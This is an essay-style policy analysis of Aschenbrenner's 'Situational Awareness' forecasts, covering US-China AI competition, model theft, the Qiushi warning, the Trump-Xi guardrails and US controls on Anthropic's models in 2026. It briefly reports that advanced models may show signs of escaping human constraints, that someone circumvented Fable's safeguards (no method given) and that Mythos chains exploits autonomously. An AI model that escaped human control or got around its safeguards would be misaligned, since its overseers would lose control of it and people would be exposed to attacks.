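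One way for a lab to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Copying good answers is much easier than working out how to produce them, though it will not usually take a lab past the model it copies. Labs also learn from published methods. Even when an American company keeps a method secret, rivals can see from its product that the result is possible, so they waste less compute on dead ends.

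Chinese labs have also become good at saving compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Zhou reports that it activates only about 104 billion of them at a time, or less than 4%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro activates about 3%. A model built this way can store a lot of knowledge while doing less computation than its size suggests.

The three-month gap is therefore a poor guide to the gap during an intelligence explosion. Distillation works because American companies sell access to their best models. If The Project moved those models to a secure site, Chinese labs could no longer train on the models' answers, and their chip shortage would hurt them more. China would then need to steal the models to keep up.

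### What is known about theft

Aschenbrenner thought that someone could pass on the key algorithms for AGI in a one-hour call. Some people objected that a thief would also need tacit knowledge, the unwritten practical experience of running huge training jobs. He replied that Chinese labs already had this experience and lacked only the algorithms. Zhou says the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent evaluation, which suggests that Aschenbrenner was right about the labs' engineering.

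Public evidence of theft is thinner than Aschenbrenner's warnings suggest, although a successful theft might stay secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a partly redacted report on the security of American AI research, makes the strongest claim, that all the leading US labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". That claim is about spies' access and does not establish that China has taken a leading model. The best-documented case, that of Google engineer Linwei Ding, is smaller. US prosecutors charged him with stealing secrets that included designs for the company's AI chips, and a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. Ordinary cybercriminals have also stolen chip designs from Nvidia, as Aschenbrenner points out, and a state intelligence service could presumably do better.

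Stolen model weights might help China less than Aschenbrenner expects. He writes that a copy of an automated AI researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion and be "off to the races". But each copy needs chips to run. With a ninth of America's compute, China could run about a ninth as many copies and test far fewer of their ideas. It might make up some of the difference by skipping safety checks, as he fears, or by stealing again whenever the Americans improved their model. A single theft would erase the American lead briefly, but China would need continuing access to stay level.

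### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

The Chinese leadership mostly talks about AI as a way to raise productivity. Xi Jinping called it a "new engine" of economic growth when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the state broadcaster's report *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (央视网, 2026). He wanted AI to run both fast and steadily, like a good horse. Yang describes AI as a new kind of production tool and warns that treating it as a form of digital life could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang thinks China should use its factories and enormous home market to put AI to work, and stop copying the Western habit of piling up compute and power.

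In the podcast interview *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, contrasts this with the American focus on AGI and superintelligence. He thinks the two countries' goals differ too much for "race" to be the right word. Beijing's treatment of imported chips fits his view. In early 2026, Chinese authorities held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 while promoting domestic suppliers, even though the H200 was better than Huawei's chips. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two years would probably have bought as many as it could.

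Countries could also compete by applying AI widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained power from general-purpose technologies such as electricity more by spreading them through the economy than by inventing them first. He says this spread takes decades, and he doubts that China is especially good at it. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence will not leave anyone decades to catch up. Ding's history therefore counts against Aschenbrenner's view only if AI progress stays gradual.

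Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than their government. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese reactions to the subject, reports that the lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. But if Aschenbrenner is right about automated research, a company could start an intelligence explosion while trying only to build a better product.

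Outsiders also can't rule out a secret state programme. Writers at ChinaTalk predicted how Beijing would treat a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington. One of them, Irene Zhang, gave a 45% chance that the state would keep such a model for itself. She pointed out that China developed its nuclear weapons and first satellite in secret, and that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Her colleagues put the chance at 10% to 20%, partly because they think Xi has learned that private companies innovate better than the state does.

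Chinese labs are clearly competing with American ones, but there is much less evidence of the all-out national effort that Aschenbrenner told the United States to plan for. He said that effort would begin only once the CCP "wakes up" to AGI, so its absence does not refute him. But that condition also makes his forecast hard to test, since the lack of a Chinese crash programme can always be explained by saying that the CCP has not woken up yet.

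### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published an article that could be read as a sign of that awakening. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

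The warning is a brief part of a long article that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and poor countries' lack of access to AI. Some Chinese readers take the key phrase, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article might also express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version on the journal's website, repeated the warning on 27 November.

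The article calls for monitoring, emergency plans and safety limits that nobody may cross, but it does not ask anyone to slow down, and it wants governments to leave industry room to experiment. It blames export controls and exclusive groups of countries for destroying trust, and suggests that cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Fan Yaolin (范, 2026), a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, takes a related position in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, published in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Fan thinks society should want AGI only if people can observe and constrain what it does, and doubts that rules added after training will be enough.

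Aschenbrenner predicted that by the time the Chinese government worried about AI safety, it would also understand the military stakes and would race. The *Qiushi* article expresses concern about safety and discusses autonomous weapons and faster military decisions, but it does not describe superintelligence as a route to dominance. However, a government with such a plan would be unlikely to publish it in a magazine.

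### The guardrails agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi had begun to discuss AI before the article appeared. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September. Later that month the leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November.

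Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only specific example. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by superintelligence, and that it should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). He added that this had nothing to do with competition. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

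These guardrails do not limit how capable either country's AI may become, how much compute it may use or how fast it may automate research. They are also hard to verify, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a human has to approve its attacks. The United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China three days before the meeting, and on the day of the meeting Trump said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed superintelligence. So the agreement does little to address Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty, that either side could gain too much by cheating.

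It does weaken his suggestion that China would negotiate only after it knew it had lost. Both governments were willing to discuss the dangers while the race was close, and each has now publicly endorsed human control. Negotiators could build on that, but they may not have enough time. Building trust through climate and health projects would normally take years, and Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence in 2028. Inspectors would also have to count Chinese compute, which outside researchers have not managed to do.

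### More than two players

Aschenbrenner counts only two sides partly because he expects the largest clusters to cost so much that only two or three leading players remain. That argument still looks right for building the most advanced models. Zhou describes a data centre in Finland, run by the Dutch company Nebius, that can hold 60,000 AI chips and draws 75 megawatts. It is large by European standards, but it draws less than a thousandth of the power that Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would need.

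Using an advanced model is far cheaper than building one. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. Roughly a dozen high-end AI chips can supply that, and almost any government could afford them. Aschenbrenner expected open-weight models to become less competitive as labs kept their methods secret, but the best ones are only months behind the leading closed models. Developing the next model still takes enormous compute, so open weights do not make every country a contender. But if a Chinese lab released the weights of an automated AI researcher, every state with a large data centre could try to start an intelligence explosion, however well the American labs guarded their own models.

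Free Chinese models also compete with the peaceful benefits that Aschenbrenner would offer other countries for abandoning their own projects. China gives away the weights of models that cost a fraction as much to run as American ones, and promises 5,000 training places to developing countries over five years. In July, 29 countries founded a Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. The American offer would need to be much better than what countries can get from China without giving anything up.

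China may become less open with its models. Chinese labs have begun to keep some models closed to make money, and ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best models. Jordan, a ChinaTalk writer, thinks the benefits of openness are too diffuse to persuade security officials who worry about giving everyone a powerful hacking tool. If he is right, the spread of open-weight models could slow just as they become dangerous, and the race would look more like the one Aschenbrenner described.

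The Gulf states have money and energy, and are willing to host AI data centers. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Aschenbrenner had warned against building clusters in "dictatorships that offer easy money", because the host government might seize what is on the site. For now, a Gulf government that seized a cluster would still depend on foreign suppliers for its next generation of chips. The Gulf states can bargain over where AI runs and who may use it, but they are not close to building superintelligence alone.

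The allies in the chip supply chain have more power. The Netherlands has the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea supplies much of the specialised memory. Any of them could delay the American effort as well as the Chinese one. Aschenbrenner would bring such countries into his proposed coalition, but this assumes they will accept American leadership even when it costs them sales to China. Taiwan is the most dangerous case. He compares its position to a world in which most of the uranium had been in Berlin in 1960, and he notes that some analysts expected China to be ready to invade by 2027, the year he gives for AGI.

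Companies can also refuse government demands. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company would not drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge into The Project more or less willingly, but this dispute suggests that some would demand conditions. Chinese labs have less room to resist. One ChinaTalk writer expects them to seek informal approval before releasing a dangerous model, because they remember what happened to technology companies that acted without it.

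## Did the essay change policy in Washington?

Aschenbrenner's essay reached people close to power, and the US government has since done several things that resemble his advice, but it is much harder to find a policy that the essay caused. Companies and officials had been making parts of his argument for years before he wrote it, and when the government acted against an AI lab in 2026, it had a more immediate reason.

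### Who took it up

Ivanka Trump praised the essay on social media, Fortune reported, and *America's Superintelligence Project* links to her post. She had advised her father in his first term but held no government post in 2024. Her praise shows that the essay had reached the Trump family, but not that the president read it or that any official acted on it.

*America's Superintelligence Project* is better evidence of the essay's influence. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, published it in April 2025. They write that Silicon Valley had for years discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. They spent a year working out how the government could run such a project, interviewed more than 100 specialists, and spoke to dozens of congressional offices to learn what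 politicians would accept.

But the Harrises had been working on AI and national security since 2020, and had investigated the labs' security from 2022 to early 2024, so they would probably have written something similar without Aschenbrenner. They are also more worried than he is about the practical obstacles. American data centres depend on Chinese components that would take years to replace, so a project built in a hurry could end up with Chinese backdoors.

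### The Commission's "Manhattan Project"

The official proposal closest to the essay came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China. The first recommendation in the Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission proposed multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

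Aschenbrenner had suggested that The Project might start with such contracts. But both of the Commission's specific measures are meant to speed up the building of AGI. Neither would merge the labs or protect model weights from spies, and Aschenbrenner thought protecting the weights was almost reason enough for a government project.

Neither the recommendation nor the chapter's key findings mention Aschenbrenner. The Commission drew on experts, published research and a hearing it had held in February 2024, four months before his essay. Someone at the Commission may well have read the essay in the five months before the recommendation, but the phrase "Manhattan Project" doesn't prove it, because others had used the phrase about AGI long before.

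The Commission also adopted Aschenbrenner's conclusion without his argument. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the annual report, nearly 800 pages long, mentions AGI only in its recommendation that America race to build it. Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

### Companies had made the China argument first

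Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument back to 2017, when China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI, warning intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz pointed to China in arguing against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests.

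In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had already called for far more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making tools. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, 20 months before Aschenbrenner's essay. After ChatGPT appeared that November, Transformer reports, policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Those ideas make up about half of Aschenbrenner's argument.

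Lobbying is only part of the explanation, because the companies wanted different things. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) notes that much of the industry feared losing the Chinese market during Trump's first term, and that chip companies later lobbied hard against Biden's export controls. Nvidia still argues that selling American technology to the world will help the country win, while Anthropic wants to keep the best chips from China for the same reason. If the race argument can support both positions, it does little to determine which policy a government chooses.

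Jacobin calls the essay a foundational text of a new Silicon Valley consensus about China. Aschenbrenner probably had more influence there than in Washington, since investors gave him billions of dollars to manage. But other companies had reasons to agree with him whether or not they had read him. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that obstacles to building data centres and power supplies endangered American dominance in AI. He has a financial interest in removing those obstacles because his company builds data centres. The argument may still be true, but its popularity among people who benefit from it is weak evidence for it.

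### Trump's race is mostly for customers

The Trump administration often talks about the race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race", and the law firm DWT (2025) describes an executive order that December as an attempt to ensure the United States "wins the AI race" by overriding or penalising burdensome state laws. But several of Trump's advisers reject Aschenbrenner's reason for racing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had effectively proven it wrong. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

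Selling chips abroad is progress if the race is for customers, but it can help a rival in a race to superintelligence. The Trump administration withdrew Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports in May 2025. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, it authorised 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in November for G42, an Emirati AI company, and HUMAIN, a Saudi one. Aschenbrenner had warned against this in a 2024 interview, asking, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

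These decisions are the best evidence that the essay did not guide the administration. Washington tightened its limits on sales to China again in November 2026, but it has not returned to treating every advanced chip as a strategic asset.

The Trump administration borrowed the essay's comparison to the Manhattan Project when it launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The mission directs the Energy Department's national laboratories to use AI in scientific research, and leaves the AI companies as they were.

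### The Project so far

Aschenbrenner expected The Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, whoever was president. It is too early to call that forecast wrong, but some parts of it have been much more accurate than others.

| Forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration of AI alarms officials | Claude Mythos, April 2026 |
| The mood in Washington changes in 2026 or 2027 | First export controls on access to an AI model, June 2026 |
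| The leading labs merge | They remain competitors |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Companies pay for most of the construction |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | The administration makes separate deals with individual countries |

Aschenbrenner was right about what would alarm the government. He had named autonomous hacking as one of two demonstrations likely to do so, and in April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces the subsequent federal actions to that announcement.

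Trump initially delayed an order on voluntary reporting because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Aschenbrenner expected fear of China to push the government to take control of AI, but in this case it delayed government action.

On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It instructs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

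Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the department probably relied on export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Nobody had used the law to restrict access to an AI model before. It is doubtful that the law covers such access, because customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. The House had passed a bill in January to cover remote access, but the Senate had not.

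Sacks, who had by then left his post, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with similar abilities. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic, and R Street, a think tank, says Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. It is hard to know how much the June order was motivated by security and how much by the government's conflict with Anthropic.

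About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, Tech Policy Press reported. Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026) says the government then lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

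In *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that plans such as licensing advanced AI made a "category error" by treating superintelligence as a product to regulate rather than a weapon to build. Washington has so far chosen something close to licensing. Officials can delay a model or restrict who uses it, but they do not direct or fund the research, or guard the weights. The June dispute was also about what customers might do with a model, not about Chinese spies stealing it.

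Still, the government now has classified tests, early access and a precedent for switching a model off. A later administration could build The Project on these powers, or it could find that they provide enough control without the expense of a merger.

### Does the government need to own AI?

In July 2024 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepted Aschenbrenner's main premises but denied that they lead to a Manhattan Project. He pointed out that weapons depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for any of them. Governments buy these from private industry and keep only the last few steps of making a weapon secret. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee so much of the supply chain.

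Tabarrok therefore thinks nationalising the labs makes sense only if a general AI model needs little extra work before the military can use it. He challenges Aschenbrenner with Aschenbrenner's own claim that today's chatbots are "hobbled" because they lack the tools and background knowledge to do whole jobs. If a military AI also needs secret data and special tools, the armed forces can protect those and rent the model like any other customer.

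At first the Pentagon behaved as Tabarrok would expect, signing a $200 million contract with Anthropic and using Claude on classified networks. Mythos fits his account less well. Sacks said that the method for getting around Fable's safeguards allowed "operability of a cyber weapon". If he was right, turning a consumer product into a weapon took very little work, and the government had no secret final step to protect. If the flaws were minor, as Anthropic said, the comparison with electricity still holds. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a critique of the June controls, objects that the administration increasingly treats AI "like a weapon".

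But the administration did not take over the labs, even when it believed that one of them was selling something close to a weapon. It used export controls, as it does for many privately made goods that armies want. Tabarrok has been right about ownership so far.

Tabarrok's argument gets weaker as AI improves. Unlike a power grid, an AI model can be stolen whole by copying its weights. And an AI able to design a new weapon by itself could do the engineers' work and produce the blueprints that he expects governments to keep secret. Officials would then have a much stronger reason to want control of the model, because it would provide the final steps toward a weapon as well as the general input.

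### Staying ahead while slowing down

The labs have kept much of Aschenbrenner's case about China but dropped the government project. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over the CCP. Like Aschenbrenner, it warns that AI could free dictators from depending on human enforcers, that a close race would discourage safety work, and that talks with China will go best from a position of strength. It proposes securing the lead by stopping chip smuggling, closing Chinese labs' access to foreign data centres, and acting against distillation.

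Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. If a tenfold advantage in compute gives a one-year lead, as in Aschenbrenner's figures, America would be about 12.5 months ahead, at the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require a hundredfold advantage, or AI that speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap.

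The company also objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. This is a substantial departure from Aschenbrenner, who expects China to accept a settlement once it knows it has lost. If the competition has no end, that moment may never come, and the United States would have to defend its lead indefinitely.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September 2026 while insisting that democracies stay ahead. He opposes a general pause, but in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

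In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Aschenbrenner's argument has the same gap when the lead is only a few months.

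Amodei's waiting period also shows why he wants tighter chip controls as well as a slower pace. Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind, so if Chinese labs kept going at full speed, one 90-day wait could use up the whole American lead, and a second would put the Americans behind. With a 12-month lead, American labs could wait several times and still be ahead. Their unreleased models give them some extra room, but nobody outside the labs knows how much.

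Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit, because large labs can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and action against Chinese distillation would protect Anthropic's sales. But the waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. The plan would also give more power over training to a government that had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models five months earlier.
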